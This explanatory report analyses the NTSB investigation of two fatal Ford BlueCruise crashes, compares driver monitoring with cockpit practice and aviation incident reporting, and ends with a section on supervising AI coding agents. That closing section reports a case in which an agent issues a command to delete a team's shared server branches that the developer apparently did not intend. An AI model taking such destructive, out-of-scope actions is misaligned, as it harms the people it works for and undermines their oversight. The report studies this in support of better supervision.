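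Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, compared Level 2 systems from seven carmakers, on sale around 2017, and found that only Cadillac's Super Cruise used a camera to monitor the driver. Most of the others judged attention from the steering, for example by checking for force on the wheel. Steering reveals little about where drivers are looking, or even whether they are holding the wheel. On the trip that ended in the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected force from the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

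That figure comes from the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), an investigation of two crashes in early 2024. Each involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. Both cars hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away. In the last five seconds before each crash, the car's camera-based monitoring system rated the driver as attentive.

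### The second pilot's jobs

The camera takes over only part of what a pilot monitoring does. Other equipment in the Ford covers some of the rest.

| Second pilot's job | Closest equivalent in the Ford | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Check the path ahead | Forward collision warning | Sounds only for hazards that the car's sensors detect |
| Check the automation | Icons on the dashboard | The driver has to read them |
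| Check the colleague | A camera aimed at the driver's face | Measures where the driver looks, not whether they are sober or thinking about the road |
| Speak up | A message and a chime | Tells the driver to look at the road, not what to look for |
| Take control | Automatic emergency braking, or slowing the car when the driver keeps ignoring an alert | The first needs a detected hazard and the second a driver who will not look up |

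A second pilot also watches and listens separately from the first. The Ford's collision warning and emergency braking use the same radars and forward camera as its cruise control, so if one function fails to recognize a stopped car, the others may well fail too. Two pilots can also make the same mistake, such as mishearing a clearance, but one may hear it correctly when the other doesn't.

A camera has some advantages over a second pilot, who may get bored or be embarrassed to correct a captain. In the 1971 simulation of a subtly incapacitated pilot, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice, whereas Ford's system reacts after a driver has looked away for five seconds. But the pilots feigning incapacitation sat normally at the controls, so a camera that checks only the direction of gaze might never have detected a problem.

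### How the Ford's alerts work

The camera sits on top of the steering column and tracks the driver's eyes and head. The software divides the driver's surroundings into zones, such as the windscreen, the central screen and the footwells, and counts the driver as watching the road only when they look at the windscreen. The alerts begin after the driver has looked elsewhere for five continuous seconds.

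A driver looking at the instrument panel gets a message there, and a chime three seconds later if they haven't looked up. A driver looking anywhere else gets both at once. If that fails, the car adds a continuous sound and an alert the driver feels. Finally, it brakes to about 6 mph if it detects the lane markings and no vehicle ahead, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the markings.

This sequence suits a driver who has passed out with their head down. It never finishes if the driver keeps glancing up, because the five-second count restarts whenever the camera detects them looking at the road for at least 0.2 seconds.

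Ford designed the camera system to detect only distraction. A separate feature checks the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it cannot work in hands-free mode, when the driver has least to do and may be most likely to nod off.

### San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10. He had owned his Ford since it was new and had driven it nearly 12,000 miles. BlueCruise was steering and holding the speed at about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone. The driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station.

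A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane ahead. Its driver's blood alcohol was around four times the legal standard for intoxication, but the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was clearly visible from 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds away at the Ford's speed. Another driver had changed lanes to avoid the Honda shortly before the Ford reached it. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver.

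The camera system had alerted the Ford driver twice in the last half-minute, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. Each time, he had been looking away from the road for at least five seconds. For the last five seconds, the car recorded where he was looking:

| Seconds before impact | Looking at | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| 3.6 | Road | 0.4 seconds |
| 3.2 | Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
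| 1.6 | Road | 0.4 seconds |
| 1.2 | Central screen | 1.0 second |
| 0.2 | Road | 0.2 seconds |

Over five seconds, the driver looked at the road for a total of one second, split into three glances. Each glance was long enough to restart the count toward an alert, so no alert sounded, and the system classed him as attentive with medium to high confidence. None of his three looks at the screen was unusual by itself, since each was shorter than two seconds, the recommended maximum in NHTSA's design guidelines for in-car screens.

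The alert sounded eight seconds before impact, early enough for the driver to act. At that speed, someone with the average response time from the takeover experiments needs about five seconds to stop. If the chime had made him study the road for a second or two, he could probably have braked to a halt or changed lanes. He evidently looked up when it sounded, since the system did not move to the next step in its warning sequence, but he was looking at the screen again within three seconds.

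Afterwards he told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He also told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, and he may well have believed it, since he had looked up repeatedly.

The NTSB attributed the driver's distraction to overreliance on the automation. He declined to be interviewed, so it based this on his behaviour and his familiarity with the system. Drivers of ordinary cars also get absorbed in navigation screens, so the crash alone cannot prove that BlueCruise caused his distraction. But BlueCruise was steering, so he did not have to keep looking up to stay in the lane, as he would have when steering by hand at 75 mph.

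### What a fifth of a second can show

A camera can register a glance of 0.2 seconds, but that may not be long enough for a driver to notice a hazard. The NTSB cites two laboratory studies that used short clips of road scenes. In the first (Wolfe and colleagues, 2019), people could detect an obvious hazard 80% of the time from clips of about a quarter of a second, though older participants needed nearly half a second. Half of the scenes contained a hazard, so participants knew to expect one.

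Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022) found that people given a brief view of each scene missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only one scene in a hundred contained a hazard. A motorway driver is much closer to this situation than to one where hazards are common, since stopped cars appear in far fewer than one view in a hundred.

Looking away for longer also slows the driver's response after looking back. In a 2007 simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, hazards appeared just after drivers looked back at the road, leaving them about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. Drivers who had looked inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds and crashed more often. They were all driving manually, so they did not also have to judge whether the car would brake by itself.

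Cockpit procedures set a higher standard for answering a challenge. Under the two-challenge rule, the pilot flying must both reply and fix the problem, or the other pilot takes the controls. The San Antonio driver received two alerts within 21 seconds, and a brief look at the windscreen was enough to clear each one. The second alert also started again at the mildest stage for someone looking at the central screen, regardless of the first.

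A carmaker could copy the two-challenge rule by making the second alert within a minute more urgent, or by ending hands-free driving after a third. Some cars already penalise drivers who ignore warnings. In Tesla's 2017 system, according to Cabrall and colleagues, a driver who ignored the first message got a flashing display, then beeps. After 30 seconds the car began to slow down, and the driver could not use automatic steering for the rest of the trip. But a driver could avoid this penalty by giving each warning a token response, because it applied to ignoring a single warning for too long.

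### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The speed limit was 45 mph, and BlueCruise was holding 71 to 72. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and killed both men.

The NTSB estimated from a hospital test that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL at the time of the crash, around twice the legal limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis, but the investigators could not tell how recently or how much it affected her.

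Twenty-six seconds before impact, an alert prompted the driver to look at the road. Throughout the last five seconds, the system recorded her eyes as on the windscreen and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But a photograph the camera took two seconds before impact shows her forearms resting on the steering wheel and a dark, rectangular object in her left hand, at the top of the wheel.

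The object was probably a phone. Investigators never had access to hers, and her records show no call or text at that moment, so she may have been using an app. They put another driver in the same position in the same model of car and had him look at a phone held against the top of the wheel, to test whether the camera could have missed it. With the phone upright or on its side, the system always recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. The camera faces the driver from below and could not detect an object between the wheel and the windscreen.

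A sober passenger in the next seat would have noticed the danger more easily than a camera. They could have seen the phone and the speedometer, and probably smelled the alcohol, as the police officer did afterwards. But they might not have said anything, especially at three in the morning after a night out together. Even trained first officers often keep quiet about a captain's mistakes.

BlueCruise may also have hidden the driver's impairment by keeping her in her lane. An impaired driver who steers by hand is likely to weave, which other motorists and the police can see.

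She also had less time than the San Antonio driver. At her speed, the bend limited her view of the Elantra to about five seconds, and a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her may have blocked part of that view before swerving away. At 45 mph she would have had nearly eight seconds. The NTSB thought that would have been enough time for an attentive driver to respond, and that the car's collision warning and emergency braking would also have been more likely to help.

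### Why the cars did not brake

Adaptive cruise control slows the Ford for moving traffic at any speed the driver can set. But Ford designed it not to slow down for stationary vehicles, meaning those the sensors have never detected moving, when the car is traveling above 65 mph. Both cars were above that speed, so their drivers were relying on a function that would not respond to the hazard ahead.

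Ford told investigators that it chose this limit to avoid false alarms. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well but can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped car. The problem gets worse at long range, where a fast car has to decide whether to brake. A car that brakes hard for a bridge may be hit from behind. Ford said it believed its handling of this risk was consistent with the rest of the industry.

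That is a sensible reason for not braking on weak evidence, but a much weaker one for offering hands-free driving at those speeds. BlueCruise works hands-free up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph the cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles while the driver has the least to do. The owner's manual says that the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system but does not mention the 65 mph limit.

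Experience could easily mislead owners. At lower speeds, the same car can slow for a stationary vehicle if its sensors detect the obstacle with enough confidence. An owner who has often seen this has no obvious reason to suspect that the car behaves differently at 70. The drivers on Victor's test track formed the same expectation in half an hour.

Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, was on in both cars. It has no such speed limit for vehicles, but it needs strong agreement between the radar and the camera. The system assigns each detection a confidence from 0 to 5 and brakes only at 5. In Philadelphia it detected a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0. It requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to react. Ford said it would not expect current systems of this type to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary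 vehicle at high speed in the dark.

US rules will require more from September 2029, when a federal standard will oblige most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, in daylight and at night, and to apply the brakes at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB estimated how this could affect a crash like the one in San Antonio. If a car that can just stop in time from 62 mph were travelling at 74 mph and started braking at the same distance from the Honda, it would hit it at about 39 mph. According to research the board cites, slowing to that speed would cut the risk of a serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

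The standard does not specify how much a car must slow when it starts above 62 mph, so the real benefit could be smaller. Still, automatic braking is the closest thing a car has to a second pilot taking control. A car that brakes for the Honda helps even a driver who never looks up, which no alert about eye movements can do.

A second pilot would also have objected to the speed in Philadelphia. The Ford had an optional cruise control feature that reads speed limit signs, but BlueCruise worked without it, and even with it on, a driver could choose to go 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB inferred that the feature was off because the car was going faster than it would have allowed.

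### Tougher tests

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which gives new cars safety ratings, already asks more of driver monitoring than Ford's 2022 system could deliver. The NTSB's comparison comes down to four differences:

| | Ford's system in the crashes | Euro NCAP's current tests |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected once they total 10 seconds within 30 |
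| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated looks |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but European Union law requires a system that monitors the driver's gaze and warns of distraction, whether the driver or the car is steering. The requirement has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026.

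Under the stricter tests' three-second limit, the last alert in the San Antonio crash would have come at least ten seconds before impact instead of eight. The rule on repeated glances is harder to apply. The NTSB counts at least 14 seconds of looking away in the last 30, but most of the glance that triggered the first alert came before that period, so about ten seconds is a safer minimum. Looking at the road for two full seconds between the alerts would also have restarted the count, and the published data do not show whether the driver did so. A better system would probably have alerted him sooner and more often, but he might still have glanced up and gone back to the map.

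Euro NCAP's phone test covers almost exactly what the driver in Philadelphia seems to have been doing. A system that passed the test should have detected her phone use, but not that she had been drinking.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began rating Level 2 systems in 2024. Its tests check how accurately a car tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a driver holding a phone-sized block, and whether a weight hung on the steering wheel registers as a hand. *Consumer Reports*, the American product-testing magazine, had started its own ratings a year earlier. The two organisations disagree about some cars, but both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its rivals.

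A good rating therefore shows that a system is better than most, which is useful to a buyer, but not that it will catch a distracted driver. Neither American organisation tests how the cruise control responds to stopped vehicles. Euro NCAP started doing so in 2024, and in its current test a car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h (about 81 mph). Euro NCAP has not run its driving-assistance tests on the Mach-E.

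The United States has no federal standard for driver monitoring. After a public meeting in March 2026 on the crashes, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy said, "We cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology" (NTSB, 2026). In letters the following month, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require systems that count repeated short glances and can distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and set tighter limits on speeding. The NTSB requested replies within 90 days, but it has no power to order the changes.

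### Attention or glance habits

A tougher test is useful only if drivers who look at the road more also notice more. There is better evidence that tougher tests make drivers look more than that looking more makes them notice more. In the insurers' institute's month-long study of Autopilot, drivers learned to do what the system required. With steering-wheel sensors, this means tugging the wheel, and with a camera it may mean glancing at the road.

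The strongest evidence on whether watching the road is enough comes from Victor's test-track study, in which reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road but more than a quarter of drivers still hit the obstacle. If drivers expect the car to brake, an alert to watch the road will not change that expectation. It might even strengthen it by leading them to think the car has everything under control as long as they look ahead.

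Alerts are still useful, because a driver who is looking down cannot see a stopped car, whatever they expect the automation to do. In San Antonio, a few more seconds of looking at the road might have saved a life. But alerts address only looking away, which is one of the two ways drivers fail. A carmaker that reports fewer long glances away from the road has not shown that its drivers respond better to hazards. To show that, it would have to compare how drivers with and without the alerts react to a hazard the car does not respond to.

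Alerts could also carry more information. A pilot monitoring says "twenty knots fast" instead of "pay attention" because a specific callout tells the pilot flying what to fix. A car can't warn of a hazard it hasn't detected, but it does measure its own speed. When a Ford passes 65 mph, the driver could be alerted that the cruise control will no longer slow down for stopped vehicles. Drivers might get used to that message too, but unlike a chime, it would at least correct a false belief about what the system does.

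### Sharing the steering

Some engineers would rather give the driver something to do. A conventional lane-centring system resists small movements of the wheel, and a firm turn may switch the system off. In shared or cooperative steering, the driver can steer the car a little to one side while the system keeps helping.

The NTSB describes work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on steering systems that drivers can override with a lighter touch. These systems keep the car less precisely in the middle of its lane, and the driver can feel it drifting slightly. The drift seems to help because it gives the driver a reason to keep a hand on the wheel and an eye on the lane. The drivers in Fridman's study similarly had a reason to watch a system that needed their intervention every nine miles.

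The NTSB cites a 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues in which drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks with newer systems, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with older systems from the same carmaker. Better steering made driving more comfortable but made drivers less attentive. It may also have prevented some errors, so less attention does not necessarily mean more crashes.

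Shared steering departs from the cockpit rule that only one pilot has control at a time. A car's steering system is more predictable than another pilot, and it pushes gently. Even so, the driver needs to know at any moment whether the system is steering. Designers also have to make sure that a nudge on the wheel doesn't switch off the automated steering without the driver noticing, as apparently happened in some of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA examined.

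A more basic limitation of shared steering is that the driver has to hold the wheel. BlueCruise already allowed small steering corrections without switching off, but the San Antonio driver wasn't touching the wheel and the Philadelphia driver was apparently resting an arm on it. To get the benefit of shared steering, a carmaker would have to give up hands-free driving, which is one of the things it charges for. Shared steering also keeps the driver involved in staying in the lane, in the hope that they will also do the separate task of looking for a stopped car 200 metres ahead.

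### Six ways to keep drivers engaged

Alerts and shared steering are two of many proposals. Cabrall and colleagues reviewed influential research on how people supervise automation, in driving and other fields, and sorted the recommendations into six groups. They wanted alternatives to what carmakers were doing at the time, which was mostly to print warnings in manuals and react after a driver had stopped paying attention. The table gives the share of studies that addressed each approach, with examples based on the cars and experiments described above.

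| Approach | Example in a car | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervising role | Don't sell Level 2 systems | Under about 5% |
| Reduce the amount of supervising | Let the automation work only on certain roads or for short spells | About 50% |
| Change how the role feels to the driver | Share the steering, so that the driver feels in charge | Under about 20% |
| Train, select or reward people | Require a lesson or a good driving record | About 50% |
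| Support the driver's thinking | Show clearly what the car can and cannot handle | About 70% or more |
| Use the surroundings and the task | Make alerts stricter in roadworks | About 70% or more |

The percentages add up to well over 100 because many studies made several recommendations. They show how often researchers proposed each measure, not whether it works. Better displays and information may be popular partly because laboratories can test them quickly and carmakers can adopt them without giving up a product.

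Airlines combine several of these approaches, including training, callouts and moving other tasks out of busy periods. Ford also used some of them. It restricts hands-free driving to mapped motorways with suitable lanes and curves. The NTSB praised this restriction because it does not depend on drivers obeying the manual. But BlueCruise did not adjust for the roadworks in Philadelphia. The lanes were still wide enough for the system, so it stayed on, with the same speed settings and five-second limit as on an open road.

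A carmaker could extend this kind of restriction fairly easily. It could cap hands-free driving at the speed above which the cruise control stops responding to stationary vehicles, or shorten the permitted glance away from the road in roadworks. Neither change requires the car to infer what the driver is thinking. The NTSB wants federal guidelines that would set maximum speeds for partial automation according to what the whole system can handle.

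The least popular idea in the research is to stop selling Level 2 systems altogether, perhaps because people who study how to supervise automation tend to assume that it will be in use. Yet there is little evidence that these systems make driving safer. In a 2024 study by the insurers' institute, Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation did not crash less often than similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better. If the result holds for newer systems too, drivers who gave up automatic steering but kept emergency braking would probably be just as safe, though they would lose some comfort on long journeys.

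## How does aviation learn from monitoring failures, and what can carmakers and regulators see?

Each car had recorded where its driver was looking, so investigators could explain how Ford's alerts had failed. If both drivers had looked up in time, nobody outside Ford would have learned of the weakness, and Ford might not have either. Airlines and their regulators have spent fifty years building ways to learn from lapses that cause no harm.

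### Confidential reports

In December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. A near miss like United's can reveal a hazard before it causes a fatal crash.

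The FAA started a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The next year NASA, which has no power over pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on the FAA's behalf. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants can send it accounts of anything that seemed unsafe. Its analysts sometimes phone the reporter for more detail, and they remove names and other identifying information before adding the report to a public database.

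The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the agency learns of a violation some other way, it usually waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has had no violations in the past five years. This gives pilots a personal incentive to report. NASA sends alerts about hazards to the FAA and others who can order changes to procedures, which NASA itself can't do.

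### From 200 reports to new procedures

Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues used these reports in *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, the NASA study that supported US Airways' advice on monitoring. They drew about 800 reports from the database and analysed the first 200 in which an airline crew had failed to keep proper track of the aircraft's path, automation or systems. Pilots had submitted these 200 reports between 1992 and 1996.

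One pilot described coming within a few knots of a stall during a climb. The pilot had been reading charts and relying on the autopilot while the other pilot made a passenger announcement, and thought the charts and the announcement should have waited until the aircraft levelled off. No accident investigator would have studied this flight, because the aircraft never stalled.

Only 23 of the 187 reports that explained how an error came to light mentioned an onboard alert, although the researchers had expected alerts to catch most of the errors. The crew noticed the error in 100 cases and air traffic control in 84, with some overlap. Where pilots gave figures, they had strayed from their assigned altitude by an average of 1,100 feet. At the time, controllers normally kept aircraft in US airspace only 1,000 feet apart vertically below 29,000 feet.

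Sumwalt and colleagues then compared these lapses with airlines' written procedures. One airline wanted a pilot to concentrate only on monitoring the aircraft, but told the same pilot to type changes into the flight computer. A large international airline had found a better arrangement for climbs and descents, in which the pilot flying asked for each entry and the other pilot typed it. The researchers recommended that crews save other tasks for level flight, and that pilots tell each other when they expect to start descending, so that both will notice if the descent doesn't begin.

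In 2002 Robert Sumwalt, who led the study, and two colleagues used its findings to explain US Airways' monitoring procedures. The FAA adopted the term "pilot monitoring" in its guidance the following year. Not all of this change was due to the study, because one airline had already renamed the role and others had changed their procedures before it was published. Its main contribution was evidence from ordinary flights that procedures often gave both pilots other tasks when one of them should have been monitoring.

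These accounts come only from pilots who chose to report, leave out lapses that nobody noticed, and give only the pilot's version of events. The researchers relied on the argument that many people are unlikely to exaggerate in the same way. That is reasonable for reports of what a crew was doing at the time, but less so for explanations of why they missed something, since it is easier to admit to being busy than to being careless. In 40% of the reports, the crew mentioned at most one other task, so a heavy workload cannot explain every lapse.

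### Flight data and crash recorders

Many airlines copy data from every flight and use software to find flights that went outside set limits, for example by descending too fast close to the ground. This lets them find unstable approaches without waiting for a pilot to report them. If many crews have the same trouble at one airport, the airline can change its procedure or ask air traffic control to change how it directs arrivals. A "gatekeeper", often a pilot from the union, can ask a crew what happened without identifying them to their managers.

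These programmes are voluntary for US airlines, and the FAA may not use data from an approved programme to punish pilots or airlines, except for criminal or deliberate acts. European rules require them for larger airliners. The data can show that an approach was unstable, but not whether the pilot monitoring noticed or said anything. Pilots' reports and line audits can help provide that information.

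After an accident, investigators examine the recorders that airliners must carry. The flight data recorder keeps data from at least the last 25 hours of flight, including whether the autopilot was on and in which mode. The cockpit voice recorder captures what the pilots said. The BEA used these recorders to reconstruct the loss of Air France 447 almost second by second, although they had spent nearly two years on the ocean floor.

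| Source | What it covers | Who sees it | Main protection for pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report | What someone noticed and chose to report | NASA's analysts, then the public without names | The FAA can't use it as grounds for punishment, except for accidents and crimes |
| Flight data analysis | Every flight that the programme covers | A small team at the airline | Only the gatekeeper can contact the crew |
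| Crash recorders | The hours before an accident | Accident investigators | US investigators may publish a transcript but not the voice recording |

### What Ford knew about its crashes

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it. The police had been unable to get information about the automation themselves.

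Both cars could send data to Ford wirelessly, but the company had not designed this service to report crashes, and the data did not include whether the airbags had gone off. The BlueCruise data stopped five and a half minutes before the San Antonio crash and covered none of the Philadelphia trip. The Philadelphia car also called 911 automatically, but the crash data that reached Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was on.

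The main BlueCruise module recorded nothing of the San Antonio crash. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost electrical power, but its hazard lights were still flashing when the police arrived. The NTSB never found out why the data was missing, and had to rely on the airbag module and the driver-monitoring system. In the Philadelphia crash, the BlueCruise module did record data, but it kept only the last two seconds before impact, along with very low-resolution pictures of the road.

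Investigators needed Ford's help to read the automation data, and Ford needed a special tool from the supplier of the driver-monitoring system. Without that help, neither the NTSB nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on. Ford deserves some credit for recording this information when no US rule required it to.

### What car recorders must capture

Nearly all new American cars have an event data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed and braking around the time of a crash. If a carmaker fits one, federal rules specify what it must record. In 2024, NHTSA increased the required recording time before a crash from 5 to 20 seconds and the sampling rate from two to ten samples a second. But the rules still do not require any information about Level 2 automation, so a recorder could meet them without showing whether a person or the automation was controlling the car.

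The NTSB first asked for automation data in 2017, after its investigation of the fatal Tesla crash with a lorry. In 2024 the government planned to start work on adding such data to the recorder rules, but NHTSA dropped the plan in 2025, according to the NTSB.

European Union rules go further. Since July 2022 for new car models, and since July 2024 for all new cars, they have required a recorder that captures the state of the car's safety and accident-avoidance systems. The rules do not name partial automation, but the NTSB says they effectively cover it because they include adaptive cruise control and automatic steering.

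### The US crash-reporting order

NHTSA does require companies to report some Level 2 crashes. Its standing general order, first issued in 2021, covers crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed the requirements for Level 2 from June 2025:

| Result of the crash | Previous deadline | Current deadline |
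|---|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 1 day | 5 days |
| An airbag deployment only | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away only | 5 days | No report required |

The NTSB's report lists tow-away crashes as still reportable, but the order now limits that requirement to Level 3 and above. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, which justify the order, give three reasons for the longer deadline. Companies had to keep staff available at weekends to meet the one-day limit, the agency often did not follow up for several days, and companies tended to call NHTSA directly about the most serious crashes.

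The longer deadline probably matters less than when it begins. A company has to report a crash only after it receives "notice", which can come from a customer, a lawsuit, a news story or the car itself. It can't delay the report to verify the information, but NHTSA does not require it to look for crashes, and drivers and owners have no duty to report them. Ford therefore did not have to report its two fatal crashes during the weeks when it did not know about them.

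This gives an advantage to companies that collect less information. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla submitted 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, and Ford submitted 35. Nine carmakers submitted fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data sent by its cars. Ford listed such data as the source for only two, and according to the description of one of those, the driver reported it. Tesla's system may also be used more or perform differently, so the figures do not show that it is more dangerous than Ford's. Comparing crash rates would require the miles driven with the automation on, which the order does not collect.

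The quality of the reports varies too. According to NHTSA, companies sometimes classified Level 2 systems as higher-level automation, or the reverse. They may also ask to keep confidential the version of the automation, whether the car was operating within its design limits, and the written account of the crash. Outside researchers would want all three to understand a monitoring failure.

The order's biggest gap is that it covers only crashes. If a driver looks up just in time to swerve around a stopped car, nobody has to report it, although pilots report similar near misses to NASA.

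### Action since the investigation

In letters sent in April 2026, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer of any crash that the order covers. It also wanted the cars' recorders to store when the automation was available, when it blocked activation, what alerts it gave and any faults.

NHTSA was already seeking comments on extending the order for three years. Most of the 14 responses supported an extension but proposed changes, including to the definition of "notice". In May, eight weeks after the NTSB published its report, NHTSA announced it would leave the order unchanged. It expects up to about 3,700 initial Level 2 reports a year, more than companies submitted in total in the order's first four and a half years. More reports will still give a distorted picture if they come mainly from companies whose cars transmit crash data automatically.

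Recent policy has focused on driverless vehicles. In July 2026 the transportation secretary asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). These systems are formal processes for finding and reducing hazards, and US airlines must already have them. The proposal would extend this aviation practice to driverless vehicles but not to Level 2 cars. A month earlier, NHTSA had withdrawn a proposed voluntary programme on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

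NHTSA has also moved to give carmakers two more years to meet the automatic braking standard due in September 2029, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. If the extension takes effect, cars without the required braking will stay on sale longer, which makes information about their near misses more valuable.

NHTSA still investigates Level 2 systems when it sees a pattern of crashes. In September 2026 it opened an investigation into openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai that owners can add to their cars. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that all five crashes involved stopped vehicles, and that they killed three people and injured 11. The reporting order covers comma.ai, but an agency that receives only crash reports cannot see such a pattern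 until crashes have happened.

### What carmakers could adopt

Carmakers could in some ways learn more than airlines do. A large airline has hundreds of aircraft, while a carmaker may have millions of connected cars on the road, many with a camera aimed at the driver's face. Ford's system recorded drivers' glances to a fraction of a second, more precisely than Berman could from the spare cockpit seat.

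A carmaker could use such data much as an airline uses flight data. It could search for cases in which the automation was on and the driver looked up and immediately braked hard, then check whether they clustered at certain speeds or on certain roads. It could also act on the results more easily than an airline, which has to persuade thousands of pilots to follow a new procedure. A carmaker can change an alert in every new car, and sometimes in existing cars through a software update.

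Privacy is a serious obstacle. Ford needs the owner's consent to collect data over the wireless connection, and drivers have good reason to hesitate. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against General Motors for sharing drivers' location and behaviour data without proper consent. Some of that data had reached insurers. Pilots accept flight data analysis partly because airlines and unions agree on who may see it. Drivers would need similar limits set in law, including a ban on passing near-miss data to insurers.

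Those limits could exclude crimes, such as killing someone while driving drunk, as the protections for pilots do. Another model is European law, which forbids crash recorders from storing information that identifies the car or its owner and restricts what the authorities may do with the data.

Carmakers would find the gatekeeper's phone call harder to copy. A private driver has no employer who can offer retraining or change their duties, and few people would welcome a call from a carmaker about their glances at the central screen. The carmaker could switch off hands-free driving for someone who repeatedly ignores alerts, but that penalty would give the driver no reason to explain what went wrong.

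Confidential reports from private drivers would probably be less useful than those from pilots. Controllers caught many of the errors in the NASA study, but a driver has nobody watching from outside. Drivers may also have little to report. The San Antonio driver told police he had not seen the stopped car clearly, and the Philadelphia driver said she did not know what had happened. NHTSA couldn't offer drivers the protection the FAA gives pilots, because states license drivers and punish traffic offences.

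Confidential reporting is more promising for people who test or supervise automation for a living. Five days before the Tempe crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit warned executives by email about frequent incidents and poorly trained operators. A confidential channel outside the company could have taken that warning to people with no stake in continuing the tests, although they would have had to act within days to prevent the crash.

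Recording whether the automation was on and notifying the manufacturer of a crash are the easiest measures to adopt. Neither requires anything new from the driver, and the technology exists, since European recorders already store similar data and many cars can call for help after a crash. These measures would have alerted Ford to both crashes promptly, but they would not reveal near misses. To find those, carmakers would need to analyse everyday driving and share the results and the miles driven on automation with an independent body that cannot punish drivers, as airlines and pilots do with NASA.

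## What does the comparison imply for people supervising other AI systems?

Carmakers could learn a great deal from records of everyday driving, and companies that sell AI agents already study their customers similarly. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's models, including its coding agent, Claude Code. Programmers were the first to use agents heavily, so most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from them.

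Like the driver of a Level 2 car, a developer supervising a coding agent often works alone, needs no special qualification and watches a system that is right most of the time. But the developer can usually stop the agent and think for as long as they like, so their mistakes show how supervision can fail even without time pressure.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a developer asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and copies may sit both on the developer's computer and on a server the whole team uses. The agent picked out branches on the server and issued a command to delete them, but the developer may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

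When manual approval is on, the agent stops before a command like this so the developer can approve or reject it. The developer has to work out what the command will do, whether they asked for it and whether it has the right target. Two pilots checking an altitude on the autopilot panel do something similar, but they have an exact figure to compare it with, whereas "old branches" could mean several things.

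The same session might include all of these actions:

| What the agent does | What the developer has to check | Can they undo it? | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the branches | Almost nothing | Nothing changes | No need |
| Edits a file in the project | Whether the new code is right | Yes, by restoring the saved version | Afterwards, with the other edits |
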